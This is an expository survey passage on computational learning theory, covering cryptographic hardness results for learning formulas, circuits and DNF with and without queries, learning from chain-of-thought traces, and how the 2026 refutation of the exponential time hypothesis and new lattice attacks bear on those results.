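Kearns and Valiant's proofs do not cover learners that can make queries, and one of their classes is easy to learn with queries. When N is a Blum integer, the learner can use queries to find the last bit of any message, and Alexi and colleagues proved that this ability is enough to decrypt the whole message. The learner could therefore factor N and then label every instance correctly.

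Angluin and Kharitonov avoided this problem in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) by assuming stronger encryption, which resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. In such an attack, the attacker has the public key and can have any strings she likes decrypted. She then receives an encryption of a random bit and must guess the bit without further decryptions. The encryption is secure if no efficient attacker guesses noticeably better than chance.

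Suppose that an efficient learner with queries exists for a class that contains the decryption functions of such a system. The attacker runs it with ε = 1/4 and responds to its requests in three ways:

- When the learner makes a membership query, she has the string decrypted and passes on the answer.
- When it asks for a random example, she flips a coin, encrypts the result and passes on the ciphertext with the coin flip as its label.
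- When it asks for an instance to predict, she gives it the ciphertext that she has to decrypt.

The learner predicts correctly with probability at least 3/4, so the attacker breaks the system. Even a weak learner would be enough, because Schapire's booster also works for learners that make queries.

Naor and Yung built the first cryptosystem of this kind in 1990, assuming that quadratic residues are hard to recognise. Later versions assumed only that RSA is secure or that factoring Blum integers is hard. As in Kearns and Valiant's proofs, the examples can contain intermediate results that make decryption simple enough for a Boolean formula to compute. A learner that can make queries could submit false intermediate results, so the formula must also check them.

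Therefore, if any of the three problems is hard, queries do not make formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits learnable. The same holds for intersections of finite automata. One automaton cannot check that all copies of an input agree, but an intersection can, by using a separate automaton for each bit position.

Formulas that use each variable only once are learnable with queries, although Kearns and Valiant had shown that they are as hard as general formulas without them. The difference again comes from copies of variables. To stop a learner from giving three copies of a variable different values, the target can include the test

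(x₁ → x₂) AND (x₂ → x₃) AND (x₃ → x₁),

where "x₁ → x₂" means "NOT x₁ OR x₂". It is true only if all three copies agree. Each copy appears twice in the test and once in the rest of the formula, so formulas that use each variable at most three times are hard even with queries.

For DNF formulas, Angluin and Kharitonov used digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. They attach to each instance a signature and a record of the steps in checking that signature. The new target accepts only if the old target accepts the instance and the record is valid. A CNF formula can check the record because each step involves only a few bits, and swapping the positive and negative labels gives the result for DNF.

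A learner cannot forge a signature for a new instance, so its queries give it no new information. Therefore, if there is a one-way function that polynomial-size circuits cannot invert, either DNF formulas are learnable without queries on distributions that a small circuit can generate, or they are not learnable even with queries. The hardness results for DNF from local generators and from LWE use such distributions, so together with the signature argument they imply that queries do not make DNF formulas learnable on every distribution.

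### Shallow circuits under the uniform distribution

The hard distributions in these proofs consist of ciphertexts, signatures and other strings that would be extremely rare in a uniform sample. If every n-bit string is equally likely, a term with t literals is true with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Deleting every term with more than 17 literals from a 1,000-term DNF formula therefore changes its value on at most 0.4% of inputs. Using this observation, Karsten Verbeurgt showed in 1990 that DNF formulas with polynomially many terms are learnable from uniform examples in time n^O(log(n/ε)), much less than the best known algorithm for arbitrary distributions takes.

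In 1989 Linial, Mansour and Nisan had found a method for circuits of any constant depth d, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. It uses Fourier analysis. We write true as 1 and false as −1, so that the parity of a set S of variables is their product. Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, and the weight of each parity is its correlation with the function, called a Fourier coefficient. For the majority of three bits,

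f(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1.

The learner estimates the coefficients of all parities of at most k variables from one random sample and drops the rest. It weights each of these parities by its estimated coefficient, adds them to get p, and predicts the sign of p. Wherever this sign is wrong, f and p differ by at least 1, so the error is at most the average of (f − p)². Apart from sampling error, this average is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. In the majority example with k = 1, the bound is 1/4 and the actual error is zero.

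For shallow circuits, a small k is enough. If one fixes most inputs at random, nearly every AND gate with many inputs receives a false one and nearly every large OR gate a true one, so the circuit collapses to a much simpler function. Linial, Mansour and Nisan used a theorem of Johan Håstad about this collapse to show that parities of many variables contribute almost nothing. Their algorithm takes time

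n^O((log(n/ε))ᵈ).

This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent is a power of log n.

The method helps little with juntas. If the target is a parity of κ variables, its only nonzero coefficient belongs to that parity, and the learner has to search all sets of κ variables to find it. The fastest known algorithm for juntas under the uniform distribution takes about N^(0.6κ) steps. So even when the distribution is known to be uniform, no known algorithm learns juntas on log N variables, or decision trees with N leaves, in polynomial time.

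### Kharitonov's evidence that the algorithm is close to optimal

Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993) proved that if factoring Blum integers is hard, formulas remain hard to learn under the uniform distribution, even weakly and with queries. The result for weak learning matters because boosting does not extend hardness from strong to weak learning when the distribution is fixed.

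The proof uses a pseudorandom generator by Blum, Blum and Shub. It starts from a secret number x₀, squares it repeatedly modulo N and outputs the last bit of each result. With N = 77 and x₀ = 4, the numbers cycle through 4, 16, 25 and 9, so the output repeats 0, 0, 1, 1. For large N, no efficient test can distinguish the first polynomially many output bits from random bits.

An instance is now a position i in the output, written in binary, and its label is the bit at that position. Every n-bit string is a position, so the examples can be drawn uniformly. The i-th number is x₀ raised to the power 2ⁱ. Someone who knows the primes can reduce this exponent to a manageable size and then compute the number with two products of stored powers. The base is the same for every example, unlike in the RSA concepts, so the powers can be part of the formula instead of part of the input.

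Positions run up to about 2ⁿ, but the proof that the generator is secure covers only a polynomially long stretch. Kharitonov therefore repeats the first 2ᵏ bits, so that the label of i is the bit at position i mod 2ᵏ, and makes k depend on the learner. Suppose that n = 100 and a learner reaches 51% accuracy in 10,000 steps. With a stretch of about a million bits, it sees at most 1% of them, whether through examples or queries. If the bits were truly random, its accuracy could be at most 50.5%. The learner could therefore be used to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which would lead to a way of factoring N. A slower learner could memorise the million bits, but the same argument would apply to it with a longer stretch.

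For constant-depth circuits, Kharitonov assumed that factoring takes at least 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c > 0. Learning circuits of depth d then takes at least

2^((log n)^(βd))

steps for some constant β > 0, again under the uniform distribution and with queries. The reason is that a polynomial-size circuit of depth d can evaluate a formula on a number of bits that is a power of log n, with an exponent that grows in proportion to d. The circuit can therefore contain a small copy of the generator, and the stronger assumption makes even the small copy hard to break. The running time of Linial, Mansour and Nisan's algorithm has the same form, with a larger constant. So although each depth has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, no single quasi-polynomial bound covers all constant depths.

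Kharitonov's theorem applies only when the depth d is a sufficiently large constant. Daniely and Vardi report that Applebaum and Raykov (2016) ruled out polynomial-time learning at depth 3 under the uniform distribution, assuming that the XOR-and-majority local generator is secure. Quantum computers can factor efficiently, so evidence of hardness based on factoring does not apply to quantum learners. In *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram obtained similar hardness results for quantum learners from cryptosystems designed to withstand quantum attacks.

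### Jackson's algorithm for DNF formulas

DNF formulas, which are circuits of depth 2, can be learned in polynomial time when the learner has both queries and uniform examples. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) found a weak learner in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, and Jeffrey Jackson then boosted it.

The weak hypothesis is a parity. To see why a good one exists, let f be a DNF formula with s terms that is true on a fraction p of inputs. At least one term must be true on a fraction p/s of inputs, and f is always true where this term is. A term is an average of parities, up to signs. For example, "x₁ AND x₂" equals

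(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4,

which is 1 if both variables are true and 0 otherwise. The average of f times the term is at least p/s, so at least one of these parities must have a correlation of at least p/s with f, up to sign. If p is small, the constant "false" does better, with a correlation of 1 − 2p. In the worst case the two are equal, and the best correlation is 1/(2s + 1). For ten terms this is 1/21, which means an accuracy of 52.4%.

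With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, too many to test individually. Kushilevitz and Mansour had found a way to search them in groups. A group might contain all parities that include x₁ and x₃ but not x₂, along with any of the remaining variables. To estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in this group, the learner queries pairs of inputs that agree from x₄ onwards and are random in the first three bits. For each pair, it multiplies the two labels and the two values of x₁x₃ together, then averages the products over all pairs. Random examples almost never contain such pairs, so this step needs queries.

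The learner starts with all parities in one group, splits it according to whether x₁ is included, then splits again on x₂, and so on. It discards every group whose squared coefficients add up to less than a threshold. Because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 groups at any stage, and the whole search takes at most 20,000 estimates. This search alone is enough to learn decision trees with polynomially many leaves, since only a few large coefficients matter in such a tree.

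For DNF formulas, Jackson used a version of Freund's boost-by-majority. In later rounds, the learner needs a parity that correlates with f under a distribution D that the booster chose. The argument about terms works for every distribution, so a good parity always exists. The difficulty is to find it. Its correlation with f under D is the ordinary Fourier coefficient of

g(x) = 2ⁿ · D(x) · f(x),

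so the learner can apply the same search to g. To evaluate g at a point, it queries f there and computes the weight from the votes of the earlier parities.

The search is efficient only if D stays close to uniform. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely under D as under the uniform distribution. Then g lies between −B and B, and the squares of its coefficients add up to at most B. The number of groups that survive and the number of queries needed for each estimate are therefore polynomial in B. If D put half its weight on a single input out of 2¹⁰⁰, g would have magnitude about 2⁹⁹ at that input and less than 1 everywhere else. The learner would almost certainly never sample that input, so its estimates would be useless.

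AdaBoost can produce such distributions, but a smooth booster keeps B at about 1/ε. With ten terms and an error of 1%, the best smooth boosters need on the order of 8,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε, and its final hypothesis is a majority vote of parities rather than a DNF formula.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Developers train language models on worked solutions as well as answers, called chain-of-thought data. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied when such steps make a hard class learnable. In their model, a generator is a rule that reads a string of bits and outputs the next bit. Applying it T times, and appending each output to the string before the next step, produces a trace of T new bits. The last bit is the answer, which the learner has to predict for new inputs.

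The main example is a generator that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose d = 2, the second-last bit has weight 1 and the last bit has weight −1. From the input 10, the generator produces the trace 1, 0, 1. The first and third steps show that the weight of the second-last bit is at least 0, and the second step shows that the weight of the last bit is negative. A learner given only the final 1 can't draw these conclusions, because it doesn't have the strings that the later steps were applied to.

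In general, each step gives one linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all of them. The class is therefore learnable in polynomial time from complete traces of a single generator, but it is hard to learn from answers alone. Joshi and colleagues show that a generator can simulate any two-layer circuit of s threshold gates in 2s − 1 steps, and such circuits include the intersections of halfspaces that can decrypt Regev's scheme. The trace contains the output of every first-layer gate, so the learner can find each halfspace separately. The steps in a trace depend on the secret, unlike the repeated squares in the RSA examples.

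### Steps from several sources

This advantage can disappear when the traces come from several generators, even if every one always gives correct answers. In the toy version of Regev's scheme, decryption computes a sum S. Six intervals of S stand for 0, and they alternate with six that stand for 1. One generator can test whether S avoids each of the 0 intervals and take the AND of the results. Another can test whether S lies in each of the 1 intervals and take the OR. The table shows the outcomes of the six tests for the two ciphertexts used earlier.

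| S | Answer | Tests in the AND version | Tests in the OR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 1 | 111111 | 001000 |
| −15 | 0 | 110111 | 000000 |

Suppose the AND generator supplies the traces for inputs with answer 1, and the OR generator supplies the traces for inputs with answer 0. The learner then sees only 111111 and 000000, which reveal nothing beyond the answers. Eve can write such traces herself, so an efficient learner would break the cryptosystem. The class is therefore hard to learn from two sources, even weakly and even if the learner knows which source produced each training trace. The proof assumes either that lattice problems have no subexponential quantum algorithms or that local pseudorandom generators exist.

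The learner can still find a good predictor for each source. For a new input, it can produce two traces, one of which is very likely to be right, but it cannot tell which. If an efficient algorithm could learn from the inputs which source contributes where, the learner could pick the right trace and the problem would be easy.

Joshi and colleagues also consider sources that each cover all inputs, with a source chosen at random for every example and no record of the choice. They take the OR version and rotate the order of its tests, which gives six generators in the toy scheme. The mixed traces have a single 1 in a random position when the answer is 1, and only zeros when it is 0. Eve can again imitate these traces, so no polynomial number of them is enough for the learner. If someone sorted the traces by source, the learner could train on one group and would need only about six times as many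 examples in total. The proof requires the number of sources to grow with d, though Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough.

These theorems show that correct steps do not guarantee efficient learning, which may be one reason developers put effort into filtering and reformatting solutions. They do not show that mixing styles harms a trained language model. The hard examples contain a built-in cryptographic key, and the generators are deterministic threshold rules, much simpler than a language model. Joshi and colleagues assume that a model can easily fit steps from a single source. They base this on practical experience, because it is false for transformers in the worst case. They also note that, in practice, models can benefit from training on data from several sources.

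Boosting gives a positive result when the learner can choose which examples to get traces for. The learner starts with a large sample of inputs and answers. In each round it draws a small batch according to the booster's current weights and receives traces for the whole batch from one source, which an adversary may change between rounds. Because the traces in a batch all come from one source, the learner can efficiently fit a predictor that, with constant probability, has error at most 1/4 under the current weights. It can repeat a round that fails. AdaBoost then combines the predictors into a vote that fits the whole sample.

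The number of traces per batch depends on the VC dimension of the class but not on the final error ε. Reaching a smaller error takes more answers and slightly more rounds, but no more traces from any one source. Developers sometimes fine-tune models in a similar way, by collecting new solutions for problems that the current model gets wrong. It is an open question whether a learner can keep the number of traces per source independent of ε without adapting its choices from round to round.

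## How far the cryptographic assumptions can be trusted

All the hardness results so far have the form "if a certain problem is hard, then so is learning", but nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. In October 2026, a standard assumption about exponential running times turned out to be false. In November and December, AI companies reported a new attack on one type of lattice and unspecified weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

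### Why some assumption is needed

If P = NP, a learner can find a consistent circuit one bit at a time. Suppose a circuit with at most s gates labelled the sample. The learner tests whether some circuit of that size fits the sample and has a description beginning with 0. This problem is in NP, because anyone who has such a circuit can check it quickly, so if P = NP the learner can solve it in polynomial time. The learner sets the first bit to 0 if such a circuit exists and to 1 otherwise, then finds the remaining bits the same way. With 100 variables and 1,000 gates, this takes about 22,000 tests. If the sample is large enough, the counting bound then guarantees that the circuit is accurate.

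A proof that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn would also prove that P ≠ NP. Ideally the reverse would hold too, and P ≠ NP would be the only assumption needed. But P ≠ NP means only that every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, which might be very rare, whereas a learner's examples are random. Russell Impagliazzo called a possible world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average Heuristica. One-way functions cannot exist in Heuristica, and nobody has ruled out that we live there. As Servedio explains, assumptions like P ≠ NP have mostly given hardness for learners whose hypotheses must take a particular form. Hardness for improper learners, which don't have that restriction, has needed stronger, average-case assumptions.

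### The obstacle to using NP-hardness

Pitt and Valiant's proof for three-term DNF formulas needs only a worst-case assumption, because any three-term formula that fits their examples reveals a colouring of the graph. A hypothesis of unrestricted form need not reveal one. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found a more general obstacle to basing hardness results for improper learners on worst-case assumptions.

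A proof that learning is NP-hard would be a reduction, which here means a method that uses a learner to decide whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. A Karp reduction turns the formula into a single learning task whose result shows whether the formula is satisfiable. A non-adaptive reduction may use many tasks, but they must all be fixed before the learner returns any results. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that if a reduction of either kind proved improper learning of circuits NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

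The polynomial hierarchy extends NP. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether there is a string that passes an efficient test. At the next level, the string must pass the test in combination with every possible second string, and each higher level adds another "there is" or "for every". Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains new problems. The hierarchy would collapse if no level above some point contained new problems.

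The obstacle does not rule out adaptive reductions, in which each task depends on earlier results, as a booster's calls to its weak learner do. However, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that even an adaptive reduction with a constant number of rounds would give a way to turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function. Cryptographers have long sought such a method without success.

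### Hardness for learners with few examples

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the obstacle by proving a lower bound only for learners that use few examples, including improper learners.

Each rule in the class corresponds to one Boolean formula φ with n variables. An instance consists of a formula and a position i. The rule labels the instance 0 unless its formula is φ, in which case the label is the i-th bit of an encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment, or of all zeros if φ has none. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so anyone who knows most of its bits can recover the whole encoded string.

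The class has VC dimension 1, because a single instance labelled 1 identifies the formula and hence the rule. A learner with unlimited time can solve the formula by exhaustive search, so it needs only a constant number of examples. With on the order of n examples, learning is fast, because the examples directly reveal most of the encoded solution.

Suppose a fast learner needs only 20 examples. To solve a formula with 1,000 variables, we can pick 20 random positions and guess their labels. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, guesses. For each one, we run the learner, decode its hypothesis and check whether the result satisfies the formula. If a solution exists, one of the guesses is right, so this method will probably find a solution. If the learner needed 1,000 examples, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses, as many as there are assignments to try.

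The theorem therefore implies that if RP ≠ NP (the version of P ≠ NP for randomised algorithms), no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class from on the order of log n examples. The reduction is non-adaptive, but the obstacle doesn't apply to it because it works only for learners with a limited number of examples. The same trade-off holds for a modified class when instances are uniformly distributed.

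Pitt and Valiant noted that if RP = NP, polynomial-time algorithms can learn a very broad range of classes from a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. Blanc and colleagues proved the converse. But an ordinary PAC learner may use any polynomial number of examples, and it can easily learn the class used in their proof. Their result therefore cannot replace the cryptographic proofs, which apply however many examples a polynomial-time learner uses.

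### Learners that must output a monotone circuit

Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, put no limit on the number of examples but restricted the hypothesis. The target is a monotone formula of size N over N variables, and the learner must output a monotone circuit, which has no NOT gates. The circuit can be much larger than the target, up to size

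N^((log N)^(1 − c)) for any constant c > 0.

The theorem is that such a learner needs at least N^(a·log N) time, for some constant a > 0, if the randomised exponential time hypothesis holds. Under this hypothesis, even randomised algorithms need time exponential in n to decide whether a 3-SAT formula with n variables is satisfiable.

The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula F with n variables into a source of labelled examples with N = 2^O(√n) bits. If F is satisfiable, a small monotone formula fits all the examples. If not, no monotone circuit of the permitted size correlates noticeably with the labels. A learner's hypothesis would therefore show whether F is satisfiable. If N is 2^√n, then N^(log N) is 2ⁿ, so a learner much faster than N^(log N) would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time.

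To build the examples, Cavalar and colleagues write a second formula encoding the claim that F has a short proof of unsatisfiability. If F is satisfiable, no such proof exists, and someone who knows a satisfying assignment can find an error in any purported proof with about √n queries. Errors are far harder to find if F is unsatisfiable. Lifting theorems convert this difference into a difference in the size of monotone formulas and circuits.

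Boosting extends this hardness to weak learners that output monotone circuits. Majority has small monotone circuits, so a boosted vote of monotone circuits is also a monotone circuit, only polynomially larger. The theorem does not cover learners whose hypotheses may use NOT gates. New variables can stand in for negated ones, as in Kearns and Valiant's proof, so proving that improper learning is hard for monotone formulas would face the same obstacle as proving it for general circuits.

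### The exponential time hypothesis is false

On 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time for formulas with n variables and any fixed clause length as

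2^O(n·log log n/√log n),

up to a polynomial factor. A computer-checked proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. A month later, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages.

The new algorithm is deterministic, so the randomised hypothesis is also false. Cavalar and colleagues' theorem therefore depends on a false assumption, as do the sharpest trade-offs of Blanc and colleagues, under which learners with slightly too few examples need exponential time. Blanc and colleagues' theorem based on RP ≠ NP is unaffected.

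The improvement is very small. Even for n = 2¹⁰²⁴, the new exponent is about a third of n, ignoring constants. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so no computer will ever hold an input large enough for the algorithm to save time.

For the same reason, a slightly weaker assumption can replace the old one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. In an equivalent form, it says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1 − c)) for any constant c > 0. They show that many lower bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent, even if the reduction itself takes time 2^O(√n). With the randomised version of this hypothesis, the reduction to monotone circuits would still rule out learning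 in time

N^((log N)^(1 − 2c)),

up to a constant factor in the exponent. With c = 0.01, log N in the exponent becomes (log N)^0.98, and the bound is still more than polynomial.

The hardness results for DNF formulas assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas or break local generators. They do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, and the new algorithm does not contradict their assumptions because it takes far longer than polynomial time.

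### Cryptography from hard learning problems

Breaking a cryptosystem can make learning easy, and a hard learning problem can be used to build a cryptosystem. In 1993 Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton showed how to build one when learning is hard on average. In their setting, both the target and the instances come from distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and the learner only has to succeed on a typical target.

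If a function takes the description of a target f and a list of instances x₁, …, xₘ, and returns the list with the labels f(x₁), …, f(xₘ), then inverting it means finding a rule that fits the labelled sample. If m is large enough, the counting bound guarantees that this rule is accurate on new instances. An efficient inverter would therefore be an efficient learner, so if learning is hard on average, inverting the function is hard too.

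If even weak learning is hard on average, the labels look random to anyone who doesn't know the target function f. Alice and Bob can then use f as a shared secret key. To send a bit b, Bob picks a random instance x and sends x together with f(x) XOR b. An eavesdropper could learn b only by predicting f(x).

For this purpose, Blum and his co-authors suggested a very simple rule that XORs the parity of log n input bits at secret positions with the majority of another log n bits, also at secret positions. For n = 1,024, the key is 200 bits long (20 positions of 10 bits each), and computing a label requires only 20 bits of the instance. Because the rule is a junta and the instances are uniformly distributed, its security depends on juntas being hard to learn even under the uniform distribution.

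It has been proved that one-way functions exist if and only if polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn on average. One direction follows from the construction of pseudorandom functions from one-way functions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist if circuits are merely hard to PAC learn. PAC hardness allows each learner to fail on a different target and distribution, while a cryptosystem needs a single way of generating keys that defeats every attacker. It is also unknown whether P ≠ NP implies PAC hardness, or whether every one-way function yields public-key encryption.

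Proving that a class is learnable can also be difficult. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a learner for a class of circuits that even modestly beats exhaustive search would yield an explicit function that small circuits of that class cannot compute. For two-layer threshold circuits, nobody has found such a learner or proved that an explicit function requires more than polynomial size. The lack of a proven learning algorithm is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

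### Quantum learners

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring. It uses the repeating cycle in the powers of a number modulo N. For N = 143, the modulus of the earlier RSA example, the powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2³⁰ leaves remainder 12, whose square is 1 modulo 143. So 143 divides 12² − 1 = (12 − 1)(12 + 1), and the greatest common divisors of 143 with 11 and 13 are its prime factors. Finding the length of the cycle is the only step that needs a quantum computer.

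A quantum learner could use Shor's algorithm on Kearns and Valiant's RSA examples, because each example contains N and e. It would factor N, compute the secret exponent and predict every label. Factoring would also let it solve their other two problems, so none of the original proofs limits quantum learners.

The classes still appear to be hard to learn. Nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for LWE. Decrypting Regev's LWE-based scheme takes only additions and comparisons of small numbers, which both polynomial-size formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits can do. The reduction from formulas to automata does not depend on the cryptosystem. If LWE is hard for quantum computers, Kearns and Valiant's three classes are all hard for quantum learners to learn, even weakly.

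### Plain and structured lattices

Plain LWE is inefficient because the public key must contain many independent lists of n random numbers. Structured versions (Ring-LWE and Module-LWE) generate n equations from a single list by rotation and changes of sign. For n = 2, the list (4, 1) gives the expressions 4s₁ − s₂ and s₁ + 4s₂. With n = 256, the public list is 256 times shorter. The US standards agency NIST chose Module-LWE for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, its main standards for key exchange and signatures that quantum computers should not be able to break.

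In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n) for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Researchers had expected the running time of quantum attacks to grow much faster with n.

At the sizes in use, the algorithm is much slower than earlier attacks. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its advantage appears only as n grows, but these standards fix n at 256 and increase security by adding more components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends that users take no immediate action, though the standards' security needs to be reassessed.

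Klivans and Sherstov's proof and Vardi's both use plain LWE, whose lattices have no such structure. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. The main learning result at risk is Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram's bound on quantum learning of constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which assumes that quantum attacks on Ring-LWE take much longer than n^O(log n). If the algorithm applies to their version of Ring-LWE, their proof no longer supports that bound. Their result for two-layer threshold circuits uses plain LWE and is unaffected.

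CIRG also mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to run in slightly less than exponential time. A similar improvement for plain LWE would refute the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, that no attack runs in time 2^o(n). The weaker assumption, that no attack runs in time 2^O(n^β) for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1, could still hold. With β = 0.9, the weaker assumption rules out learning decision trees with N leaves in about N^((log N)^0.8) time, ignoring factors of log log N in the exponent.

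### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but the statement does not name any algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

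US agencies had already referred to the discoveries in two notices on 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate notice from the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

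Nothing announced so far refutes an assumption behind the learning results. The NIST standards use structured forms of LWE, and Ryan notes that the most practical attacks on them make essentially no use of that structure. A practical attack on plain LWE would therefore probably threaten the standards too, but the companies say the standards are unaffected. The findings could still concern factoring, since the companies did not specify the affected problems in their statement. The Rupture Brief points out that the companies have not said whether elliptic curves, which secure Bitcoin's signatures, are affected, but none of the learning results depends on elliptic curves.

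### What each kind of break would undo

The theorems are about how the running time of an attack grows with key size, while a cryptosystem in use has a fixed key size. By the usual estimate, the number field sieve, the fastest known classical factoring method, takes about 2⁸⁷ steps for a 1,024-bit number and 2¹¹⁷ for a 2,048-bit one. An attack a thousand times faster would matter to anyone using 1,024-bit keys but would not affect any of the theorems.

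The hardness results for learning might survive even if RSA were broken in practice. If someone could factor n-bit numbers in about 2^(n^0.1) steps, a 2,048-bit number would take fewer than five steps, ignoring constants. But 2^(n^0.1) eventually exceeds every polynomial, so Kearns and Valiant's proofs would still hold. Kharitonov's bound for constant-depth circuits would also hold, because it assumes only that factoring takes at least 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c > 0. By contrast, the attack on structured lattices changes the asymptotic picture without affecting the security of any key in use.

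The table shows what would happen if each assumption failed.

| Assumption that fails | Results that lose their basis | Other support for hardness |
|---|---|---|
| A particular key size is secure | None | Not needed |
| Factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm | Kearns and Valiant's proofs from RSA, residues and Blum integers; Kharitonov's bounds | LWE, for formulas, automata and threshold circuits |
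| LWE has no 2^o(n)-time attack | Vardi's sharpest bounds for juntas and trees | The assumption that LWE attacks take more than 2^O(n^β) time |
| LWE has no polynomial-time attack | Klivans and Sherstov's result; all of Vardi's | Local generators, for DNF formulas |
| Local generators are secure and random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute | Hardness of DNF formulas with very few terms | LWE, for DNF formulas with polynomially many terms |
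| One-way functions exist | All the cryptographic results | NP-hardness, for restricted learners |

The cryptographic limits on black-box boosters with noisy labels need only one-way functions, so they don't depend on the hardness of factoring or LWE. If one-way functions did not exist, the construction of Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton would give an efficient algorithm for finding a consistent circuit for typical targets from any distribution that a computer can sample, at least for infinitely many input lengths.
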